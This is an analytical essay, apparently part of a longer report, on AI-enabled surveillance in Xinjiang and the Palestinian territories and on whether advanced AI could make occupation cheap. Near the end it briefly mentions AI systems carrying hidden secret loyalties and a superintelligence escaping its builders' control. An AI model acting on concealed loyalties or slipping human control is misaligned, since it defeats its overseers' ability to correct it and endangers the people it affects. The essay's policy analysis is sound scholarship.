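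This may explain why Iran held out, but it fits Venezuela less well. Aba-namay's evidence comes mostly from the sanctions, and Maduro stayed in power through years of them until American soldiers removed him. His government then united behind Rodríguez, and Washington could get what it wanted because ministries and soldiers still followed her orders. A fragmented government might have been unable to deliver the oil revenue.

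The pressure and the demands differed greatly between Venezuela and Iran, so the SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026) goes too far in attributing the difference between the two cases to the regime rather than the pressure. Each government's behavior also varied with what Washington asked of it. Rodríguez gave up oil revenue but stalled on elections, and Iran rejected the 15 points in March but signed a milder text in June. The type of regime stayed roughly the same within each country, so these comparisons suggest that the size of the demand mattered. They do not prove it, since Iran had also suffered three more months of war and blockade by June.

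Venezuela and Iran differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate a cause. Venezuela has also been complying for less than a year, and Rodríguez has not yet had to meet a demand that would end her presidency.

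## Automated surveillance in Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories

China in Xinjiang and Israel in the West Bank police people who never consented to it, and both have built large digital surveillance systems to help. The United States, by contrast, pressured the governments of Venezuela and Iran in 2026 without trying to police their people.

Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. Beijing began a "Strike Hard" campaign in 2014, which became much harsher after Chen Quanguo took over as the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Chen had advantages that a newly arrived foreign army lacks, including household registers, ID cards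 and a large bureaucracy.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police program that gathers data about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. A state-owned military contractor built it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that officials use to access the platform. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app and reconstructed many of its forms and menus. The researchers had no password, so they never saw the central system.

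| Source of data | What it recorded | What could lead to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Gas stations | License plates and drivers' ID cards | Someone other than the owner buying fuel |
| Electricity meters | Household consumption | An "unusual" amount |
| Checkpoints | Faces, ID cards and phones' hardware numbers | Leaving one's home district without permission |
| Phones | Location and installed software | Going "off-grid," or using WhatsApp or another of 51 listed tools |
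| Home visits | Religion, relatives and travel | Relatives abroad, or seldom using the front door |

The app sent each alert to officials as an "investigative mission." If a household had used too much electricity, the app showed the dates and the meter reading. An official went to ask why and selected the household's answer from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and "no explanation." He then recorded whether the police should look further. The app also logged his location and scored his work, so his superiors could monitor him too.

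It is unclear how much of this was artificial intelligence. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists quotes James Mulvenon, an American expert on Chinese classified documents, who called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgment. But Human Rights Watch found from the app's code that much of the system seemed to consist of if-then rules, such as an order to investigate whenever a driver was not the car's registered owner. One menu let officials record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, an option they would not have needed if the platform had shared data with other provinces. Police did use AI to recognize faces at checkpoints, even if simple rules flagged many of the suspects.

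### What officials did with the flags

In 2019 ICIJ published leaked bulletins about the platform. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown of a June 2017 bulletin, which covers about a week in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

| What happened to the people flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
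| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total | 24,412 | |

The breakdown leaves out 419 people, fewer than 2 percent of the list, so officials can have cleared at most that many. Some of the 419 may have been errors of another kind, because the list included dead people whose ID cards someone else was using. Human review was supposed to separate real suspects from false alarms, but that week it mostly led to detentions.

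China called the documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational training centers whose students could go home regularly. The leaked camp manual requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and keep detainees for at least a year. Experts who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them authentic.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyzes a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged and officials had detained. The list gives "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining only about 10 percent of them. About four in five of that group were relatives of someone else under suspicion, and the rest had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The authorities accused no one in the group of committing or planning violence. Officials detained one woman on the list because she had received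 four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. They sent a man to a camp partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

Obeying today does not protect a person from detention if the police are punishing something he did thirty years ago. Fear of being flagged also made people do things that looked suspicious. A young woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that an official had called her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had used her phone number. The mother panicked and used her son's ID to buy a SIM card. Two days later, the police detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call abroad.

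Quotas made the selection of detainees worse, as they had in the Phoenix program in Vietnam. An official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues had at first arrested people for spreading terrorism videos or funding a militant group. After every locality received an arrest quota, he said, they began detaining drunkards, lazy people and quarreling neighbors and accusing them of extremism. Later, tired officials faked their checks to spare people. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields and enter his "yes" as proof that all was well. The platform's records of these visits reflected officials' incentives as well as villagers' behavior.

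### Police, checkpoints and camps

Xinjiang kept recruiting police as surveillance software spread. In the year to July 2017, the region advertised 90,866 security jobs, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009 after the Urumqi riots, according to the Jamestown Foundation. About 95 percent were for assistant police, linked to an estimated 7,500 small "convenience police stations" on street corners. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) describes the hiring partly as a way of co-opting minorities. The jobs paid well for people with little education and attracted many Uyghurs, whose income then depended on policing their neighbors.

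By 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police and other security positions per 100,000 people, compared with 212 nationally, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*. That is only about 5 per 1,000, a quarter of the ratio that American planners used for occupations. But it leaves out the paramilitary People's Armed Police and some 200,000 officials whom the government had sent since 2014 to visit and monitor families, sometimes staying in their homes. If all the officials had served at once, adding them would have brought the total to about 13 per 1,000 residents, or 24 per 1,000 Turkic Muslims, but the true ratio at any one time was probably lower because they served over several years. Official budgets show that the region's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan ($8.6 billion).

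The camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. Like the Soviet deportations from western Ukraine, internment on this scale is closer to brute force than to coercion. The Chinese government says there were thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 and none in the next three years. Outsiders can't verify the earlier count, and the internment alone could explain the reported drop. The government introduced the platform, the new police and the camps at nearly the same time, so nobody can measure how much the platform contributed to the drop.

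Its clearest contribution was to sort people at checkpoints. A week after the police released a man named Alim from several weeks in detention, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. A guard who didn't know Alim could therefore enforce a restriction that someone else had imposed that morning. Under Mao, the state had confined nearly everyone to the place where they were registered. Human Rights Watch argues that the new system let officials restrict chosen people while allowing workers the economy needed to move around. This would protect *E*, the yearly gain from the territory, although the hiring and the camps raised *C*, the cost of controlling it.

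### Xinjiang after the camps

In December 2019 Xinjiang's governor said that all the "trainees" had graduated. An Associated Press reporter who toured the region in 2021 found most of the razor wire and many of the street cameras gone. But the state had moved many people from camps to prisons. According to official reports, prosecutors in Xinjiang charged 540,826 people from 2017 to 2021, including people accused of ordinary crimes. A leaked list showed that nearly one in 25 residents of one rural county had received a prison sentence on terrorism-related charges.

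By 2025 Beijing was presenting Xinjiang as a success. The region reported about 300 million tourist visits in 2024, and President Xi Jinping visited Urumqi in September 2025 for the autonomous region's 70th anniversary. The UN human rights office had said a year earlier that many problematic laws and policies remained in place. In January 2026 UN experts warned that the state was still placing Uyghurs and other minorities in jobs under conditions that could amount to forced labor.

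Surveillance may have allowed the government to withdraw some of its street patrols once it had broken any organized opposition. Long prison sentences and the memory of the camps could have had the same effect without much software. The detailed leaks about the platform date mostly from 2017 to 2019, so there is little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

### Rare insurgents and false flags

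Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to find are rare. If 5,000 insurgents live among 10 million people, a test that flags 99 percent of insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else will flag 4,950 insurgents and 99,950 innocent people. Fewer than 5 percent of the flags will be correct. In a more extreme real case, described in one of the leaked bulletins, police counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Zapya, 32 of whom had joined groups that China considered terrorist. That is about one in 58,000, so using the app was almost worthless as a sign of terrorism.

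The police can demand stronger evidence before they flag anyone, but then they miss more insurgents.

| Threshold | Insurgents caught | Insurgents missed | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 4,950 | 50 | 99,950 | 5% |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.02%) | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,999 | 60% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma." A low threshold makes police spend their time on false alarms and angers innocent people, while a high one leaves real opponents free to organize. They argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma because dissidents are rare, people change their behavior to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data.

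Rarity alone is a weaker obstacle than they suggest. If a better test still caught 99 percent of the insurgents but wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of other people, 83 percent of its flags would be correct. A second, independent check as good as the original test would do the same. Checking is also feasible. If two officers spent a day on each of the 104,900 people flagged at the low threshold, the work would occupy about 840 officers for a year, and Xinjiang hired far more than that. The other two reasons are stronger, because they explain why a test may never become that accurate and why the second check may not be independent. Xinjiang's reviewers had quotas to fill, so they had little reason to clear anyone.

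People also still have an incentive to obey when only a low share of flags are correct. At the low threshold, an insurgent has a 99 percent chance of being flagged (*p*) and an innocent person a 1 percent chance (*q*), so staying out of the insurgency is still far safer. The incentive weakens if the police widen their criteria so much that *q* is high too. A million detainees would be about one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims, counting children.

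Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash," in which a regime tightens its criteria, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens them. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. That November, protests against lockdowns spread nationwide, and on December 7 the government dropped most of its restrictions. Some of the early protests were in Urumqi, after an apartment fire there killed ten people. Most of the protesters were Han, but the protests show that heavy surveillance did not make open dissent impossible even in Xinjiang's capital.

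The example only partly fits the argument. A health code is meant to predict infection rather than dissent, and the government also had economic and medical reasons to end the lockdowns. It later detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects, but they have doubts about its ability to pick out unknown opponents from millions of people. They add that Iran's street cameras failed to enforce its dress code for women or to prevent the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, possibly killing more than 30,000.

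### Face recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from the rest of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for face-recognition technology. It first showed that unrest leads police to buy more of this technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

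Police buy face recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused the unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. They applied a statistical procedure to find the local conditions, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China, that best predicted whether a place would have unrest. They then tested whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

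A one-standard-deviation increase in AI bought by police reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests by about a quarter. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities.

When Beraja and colleagues examined AI and high-resolution cameras together, the effect of weather on unrest fell by half or more. But in average weather, places with more of both had more unrest, perhaps because police had acquired the technology where unrest was growing. The combined estimates imply less unrest in these places only when the weather was clearly better for protest than usual. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect.

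Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the opposite of what happened in Xinjiang, and it suggests that software can replace some police where the state is already firmly in control. The study provides little evidence about Xinjiang itself because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts there.

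In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) interprets the early evidence to mean that fewer people protest once police acquire such systems, and expects automated policing to need far fewer officers. The lockdown protests of 2022 suggest that such systems do not always deter protest, but the data in *AI-tocracy* end before them. The two may be compatible, because facial recognition may deter a small local protest, where each participant stands out, but not crowds in a dozen cities at once. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

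### Blue Wolf and the West Bank checkpoints

Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967, and about three million Palestinians live there. The Palestinian Authority polices the main cities and has often arrested militants in coordination with Israel. The Israeli army controls most of the remaining land and can enter the cities when it chooses.

Blue Wolf is an Israeli army phone app. A soldier photographs a Palestinian's face, the app searches a military database for a match, and a color shows whether to arrest, detain or release the person. In November 2021 The Washington Post reported, based on interviews with former soldiers, that units had competed for prizes by taking the most photographs, including pictures of children and old people. The competition rewarded units for adding people to the database whether or not those people were dangerous.

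In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron, where several hundred Israeli settlers live among some 200,000 Palestinians. Cameras scan people's faces as they enter a checkpoint and compare them with the database. If the system finds no match, a soldier can identify the person manually, and the system will recognize him next time. It can also mark someone to be refused passage, even at a checkpoint he has to cross to get home.

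This technology is partly meant to reduce what the army calls friction, or direct contact between soldiers and residents. In 2019 Israel opened face-recognition gates at large crossings from the West Bank, and workers with permits who had often waited for hours could pass in minutes. In 2022 the army mounted a remote-controlled launcher for stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at a Hebron checkpoint. With less contact, soldiers are less likely to be stabbed or to shoot someone by mistake, which could make control easier to maintain. The army says its operations fight terrorism and improve Palestinians' quality of life. But the faster gates didn't change who needs a permit, and soldiers built much of the Blue Wolf database by stopping people in the street, which increased contact.

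The occupation still needs many soldiers. Early in 2025, the UN counted 849 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles to movement in the West Bank. Israeli forces and settlers killed about 1,000 Palestinians there in the two years after October 2023. In January 2025 the army began a large operation against armed groups in the refugee camps of Jenin and Tulkarm, and it later sent in tanks for the first time in about two decades. The fighting displaced about 40,000 people. The camps had been under close surveillance for years, but identifying people was not enough to stop them from organizing and arming.

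Surveillance may still have prevented attacks. The army publishes no data that outsiders could use to check this, and most of what they know about the systems comes from former soldiers and human rights groups.

### The Gaza border on October 7

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, and Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, took control there in 2007. Israel then watched the territory mainly from outside, using drones, intercepted calls and a guarded border. In December 2021 it completed a barrier about 65 kilometers long that cost more than $1 billion. The barrier included underground sensors to detect tunnels, radar, cameras and remote-controlled guns.

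On the morning of October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets. Small drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communication towers and remote-controlled guns along the border, and fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places. The fighters and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. More than 5,000 people crossed the border. Fewer than 800 soldiers were guarding it that morning, which was a Saturday and a Jewish holiday. A few days earlier, the Israeli army had moved some troops from the Gaza border to the West Bank, where it feared more violence.

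The army published the main results of its investigations in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, followed in March. Both found that Israel had misread Hamas's intentions. Senior officers believed that Hamas wanted calm and economic relief. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023, and by seeking more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. The army also expected a ground attack to breach the fence at no more than about eight points.

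Israel had collected strong evidence to the contrary. By 2022 its intelligence services had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, which they code-named Jericho Wall, but officers considered it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young women who watched the border cameras had also reported rehearsals near the fence.

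On the night before the attack, the Shin Bet noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had come into use in Gaza. This had happened before without an attack following, and officers consulted one another but did not send large reinforcements. This is another case of the threshold problem, since an army that mobilized for every such signal would soon exhaust its soldiers but may wait too long if it holds out for certainty. There was other evidence, though, and officers who had taken the captured plan seriously would have had good reason to react to a weaker signal.

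The Shin Bet also reported that it had struggled to recruit and run informers in Gaza, where its agents could not move freely. A panel of retired officers concluded in November 2025 that Israel had exceptional intelligence but still failed to give a warning. The security services or officers chosen by the army ran these inquiries, and the government resisted an independent state commission through 2025. The findings may therefore include too little about political decisions, such as letting Qatari money reach Gaza. But the services had no obvious reason to invent evidence that they had ignored their own analysts.

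### Israeli control of Gaza since 2023

Israel responded with an invasion. By late 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, and the war had destroyed or damaged most of the territory's buildings. Israel also used AI to choose targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported on Lavender, a program that rated how likely Gazans were to belong to an armed group. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that the number depended on where they set the cutoff. A check of a sample found that about 90 percent were marked correctly, which would mean that up to 3,700 people were marked wrongly. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system only helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

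The force did bring results. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, and under the ceasefire of October 2025 Hamas released the last 20 living hostages. The army kept about 53 percent of Gaza's land, behind a boundary called the yellow line. But nearly all of Gaza's two million people were on the other side, where Hamas's police were back on the streets within days and publicly executing some of their rivals. Israel had armed Palestinian militias to oppose Hamas, but the leader of the best-known militia died in a clash with other Gazans that December.

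Israel could have tried to govern the rest. Policing two million people would take about 40,000 security personnel under the rule of 20 per 1,000 residents, far fewer than the roughly 300,000 reservists Israel called up in October 2023. But reservists have jobs and families to return to. In August 2025 the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, opposed a plan to occupy all of Gaza, warning that it could become a trap. Israeli media had reported an official estimate that military rule would cost about 20 billion shekels (more than $5 billion) a year.

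In November 2025 the UN Security Council approved an international force and a temporary administration for Gaza. A committee of Palestinian officials began to form in January 2026, while Hamas still had its weapons. Israel still held about half of the territory, but most of that land was nearly empty, and the people Israel had wanted to control were living under Hamas.

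## Whether AI could make control cheap

Surveillance has not yet made hostile populations easy to rule, but some writers expect much more capable AI to give one country power over all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *The free world must prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever leads in superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, will completely dominate everyone else. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories could build the new weapons in enormous numbers. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years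 in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leader destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary could use them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overcome their nuclear weapons and could decide their fate. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain such an advantage.

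### From disarming to governing

Even the military part of the claim needs strong assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that military power would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts it could, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect superintelligence soon but still list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult problems an American project would have to solve.

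*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the prediction that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralize its opponents' defenses. Even if this prediction is right, the main use the paper describes for that advantage is forcing rivals to shut down their AI programs. This is a demand on governments, and it is much easier to meet than a demand that whole populations obey a foreign ruler.

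Neither Aschenbrenner nor Hendrycks and his colleagues explain how the winner would get from disarming a country to governing it. Their historical comparisons don't show how either. The Gulf War drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The conquistadors had many thousands of indigenous allies, smallpox killed much of the population, and Spain then ruled largely through local nobles. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

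The political scientist Alex Weisiger takes the opposite view in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a decisive battlefield victory would not remove the political limits on what a victor can achieve. He writes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan.

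That is true of the capacity to defeat armies, but in 2003 the United States had less than a third of the troops that the usual rule recommends for policing Iraq. If this shortage contributed to the failure, AI that supplied the missing police might have changed the result. Weisiger considers AI as a commander, a weapon and a propagandist, but not as a policeman or a clerk, so he does not show that the old limits would survive if machines did most of the work of an occupation. AI might ease some burdens of control more than others.

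### Finding resisters

AI could replace most of the interpreters, interviewers and analysts that an occupier needs. Interviewing 20 million adults for an hour each month would take about 125,000 full-time interviewers who spoke the local language. A language model could hold the same conversations for the price of computing, and could compare all the answers with one another. Such a model would have helped the American advisers in Vietnam, most of whom had no training in Vietnamese.

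Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, with near-perfect lie detection. If that worked, it would change the problem more than any number of cameras could, because an occupier could punish only the people who helped the resistance. That would raise *p*, the chance of punishment for resisting, and lower *q*, the chance of harm after complying. But he offers no evidence that such lie detection is possible. The systems in Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories were good at recognizing people already in the authorities' records, but much worse at revealing what people intended.

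Reliable lie detection would not be enough on its own either. Somebody has to choose the questions and act on the answers, and officials with arrest quotas to fill may detain people the machine has cleared. People can also refuse to be interviewed, and then the occupier needs somebody to force them to attend.

### Enforcing orders

Aschenbrenner expects millions of robotic police. Each would replace more than one soldier, because soldiers need time at home between tours. Keeping 500,000 soldiers in Iraq would have taken an army of a million, but about 667,000 machines could fill the same posts if each spent a quarter of its time under repair.

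No government has yet policed a large population mainly with robots. Israel's remote-controlled launcher at a Hebron checkpoint could fire stun grenades, but soldiers still had to search houses and make arrests. Drones can watch and kill from the air, but they are of little use for searching a cellar or walking a prisoner to jail. An automated police force would need robots that can open doors, climb stairs and restrain struggling people without killing them.

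Reliability matters because a police force deals with so many people. If 100,000 machines each had 20 encounters a day and wrongly used force in one encounter out of 10,000, they would do so 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. Human soldiers also make mistakes, often because they are afraid. A commander can order a machine to hold its fire even at the risk of losing it, so machines might harm fewer innocent people than frightened soldiers do, but that would depend on how much the commander cared about avoiding such harm.

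Machines that run the same software also share the same weaknesses. Unlike with human police, a trick that fools one robot will probably work on all of them until the next update. Weisiger thinks a military AI would be likely to have such weaknesses, especially when it is new, and that motivated adversaries would find them.

Resisters could also attack the machines, or the power stations and repair shops they depend on. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and he expects that an AI-equipped army would have to replace equipment constantly. If a robot stops when it loses contact with headquarters, resisters can disable it with a transmitter. The army could let its robots carry on alone, but then commanders couldn't call them off when they made mistakes.

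### Loyal machines and their commanders

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing these people with machines loyal to one person. Aschenbrenner similarly expects that a perfectly obedient robotic army would end the risk of coups and rebellions.

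AI is the strongest reason to think that the past could be a poor guide to how hard control will be. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021 partly because each commander expected the others to surrender. A robot has no family to protect and does not change sides because it expects to lose. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army killed collaborators in the 1940s to frighten others, but that would not work on a robot.

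But somebody has to command, program and repair the machines. Suppose 10,000 engineers and operators replace 600,000 police and soldiers. The ruler then has far fewer people to keep loyal, but each of them can do much more damage. An engineer who controls the software might take the whole force with him if he changes sides, whereas a police chief takes his district. Forethought also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. To guard against this, the ruler could divide the machines among separate commands, use different software in each and pay people to check them all. Each precaution would add to the cost and to the number of people he depends on.

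AI developers could also train models to refuse some orders. Anthropic trains its general-access models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. This instruction is a weak protection against a government that trains its own model, and Claude was already part of the targeting system that the United States used against Iran. But a model's obedience depends on how its developers train it, so rulers who buy their AI from someone else may not get complete obedience.

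The machines might also end up under no one's control. Katzke and Futerman note that people who want to race for superintelligence assume it could defeat the armies of great powers. A superintelligence that could do this would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

### Administering services

Occupiers need few administrators of their own when local officials keep working for them, as they did in wartime France and postwar Japan. AI would reduce the number needed most where local officials refuse to serve or have fled. In western Ukraine, Moscow had to bring in officials who often spoke no Ukrainian. AI could translate for such officials, answer letters, calculate taxes and check payrolls, so a small staff could do more.

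Whether AI could replace a whole civil service is much less certain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A civil service has easily checked tasks, such as calculating water bills, but it also has open-ended ones, such as deciding which of two families owns a well when the land office has burned down and both have witnesses.

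An occupier could ignore some of these limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that safety-critical uses of AI lag decades behind invention. Regulation and professional caution cause part of the delay. A military governor can abolish both by decree, but a decree can't produce accurate land records, a working power grid or residents who report their incomes honestly. Kapoor and colleagues add that institutions can reform to make better use of AI, but an occupier would have to make those reforms in a country where many people want the occupation to fail.

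Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a more basic objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relationships among people, and they do not expect AI to produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy." Their view of what AI is could prove wrong if systems become much more capable, but it fits the Afghan payroll, which had good fingerprint data and still did not show officials in Kabul who was at his post.

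### Winning consent

AI can persuade people better than expert humans can, at least in typed conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders argue with volunteers about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, which closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with 12 when it was slowed down.

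AI also changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

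An occupier would also have to get people into such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Four in ten people in the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, because participants whose chats offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

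An occupying army could make everyone talk to a chatbot before renewing an ID card, so the shortage of conversations would matter less to it than to a company. Weisiger expects people who suspect AI propaganda to become more hostile. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than an ordinary chat, but it still shifted their views. But few Americans have strong feelings about a universal basic income, and no foreign army was making the argument. People under occupation can also compare what a chatbot tells them with what they see in the street.

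People who thought better of the occupier would not necessarily obey it. Villagers in South Vietnam often showed support for both sides because both could punish them. Someone who likes the occupier slightly more than before will still keep quiet if informing could get his family killed.

### Assurance and support at home

Military superiority makes promises harder to believe, but AI might make them more credible. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler suggests that AI could design inspection systems that protect legitimate secrets and build defensive weapons that a rival could recognize as defensive. Two countries that can still hurt each other might both gain from such systems.

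Automated guarantees work less well after one side has won completely. A disarmed country could trust such a guarantee only if the victor could not switch it off. To offer one, the victor would have to give up some of the power that made its advantage decisive, perhaps by letting another country control some of its weapons. This may be technically possible, but a state that had just won absolute superiority would have little reason to do it.

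AI could help an occupier keep its promises to individuals. Soviet officials in western Ukraine often broke their promises of amnesty. If every checkpoint used the same list of people with amnesty, a local officer could not ignore an amnesty so easily. But the occupier could also change a person's status overnight, as the Chinese government did to people in Xinjiang. The technology would therefore help the occupier treat people more consistently without giving them a reason to trust the occupier.

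Using machines instead of soldiers would spare an occupier the military deaths that have often turned voters against long wars. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to destroy a rival's military without significant casualties for the winner. Voters would still care about money, prices and what the machines did in their name, as the Republican losses during the Iran war suggest. Automation would probably let a democracy continue an occupation for longer, but that helps only if the occupation eventually becomes cheaper or more profitable.

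### What would make an occupation pay

A conquest is profitable if the yearly gain, minus the yearly cost of control, eventually covers the cost of the war. The figures below are invented, because nobody has measured what an automated occupation would cost. They assume a country of 30 million people that needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, or 600,000 in total. Of these, 200,000 are foreigners who cost $250,000 a year each, and 400,000 are local police who cost $10,000 a year each. Automation replaces 160,000 of the foreigners with machines that cost $50,000 a year each, and it halves the other costs of control.

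| Billions of dollars | Without AI | AI makes the war cheap | AI also automates control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign personnel and machines, per year | 50 | 50 | 18 |
| Local police, per year | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Administration and services, per year | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Losses to resistance, per year | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total cost of control, per year | 70 | 70 | 28 |
| Gain from the territory, per year | 30 | 30 | 30 |
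| Cost of the war | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Balance after ten years | −600 | −420 | 0 |

Cutting the cost of the war by 90 percent, from $200 billion to $20 billion, is a one-time saving, and the occupier still loses $40 billion every year. Automation turns that yearly loss into a gain of $2 billion. At that rate, the occupier would recover the cost of the $20 billion war in ten years, but would need a century to recover $200 billion.

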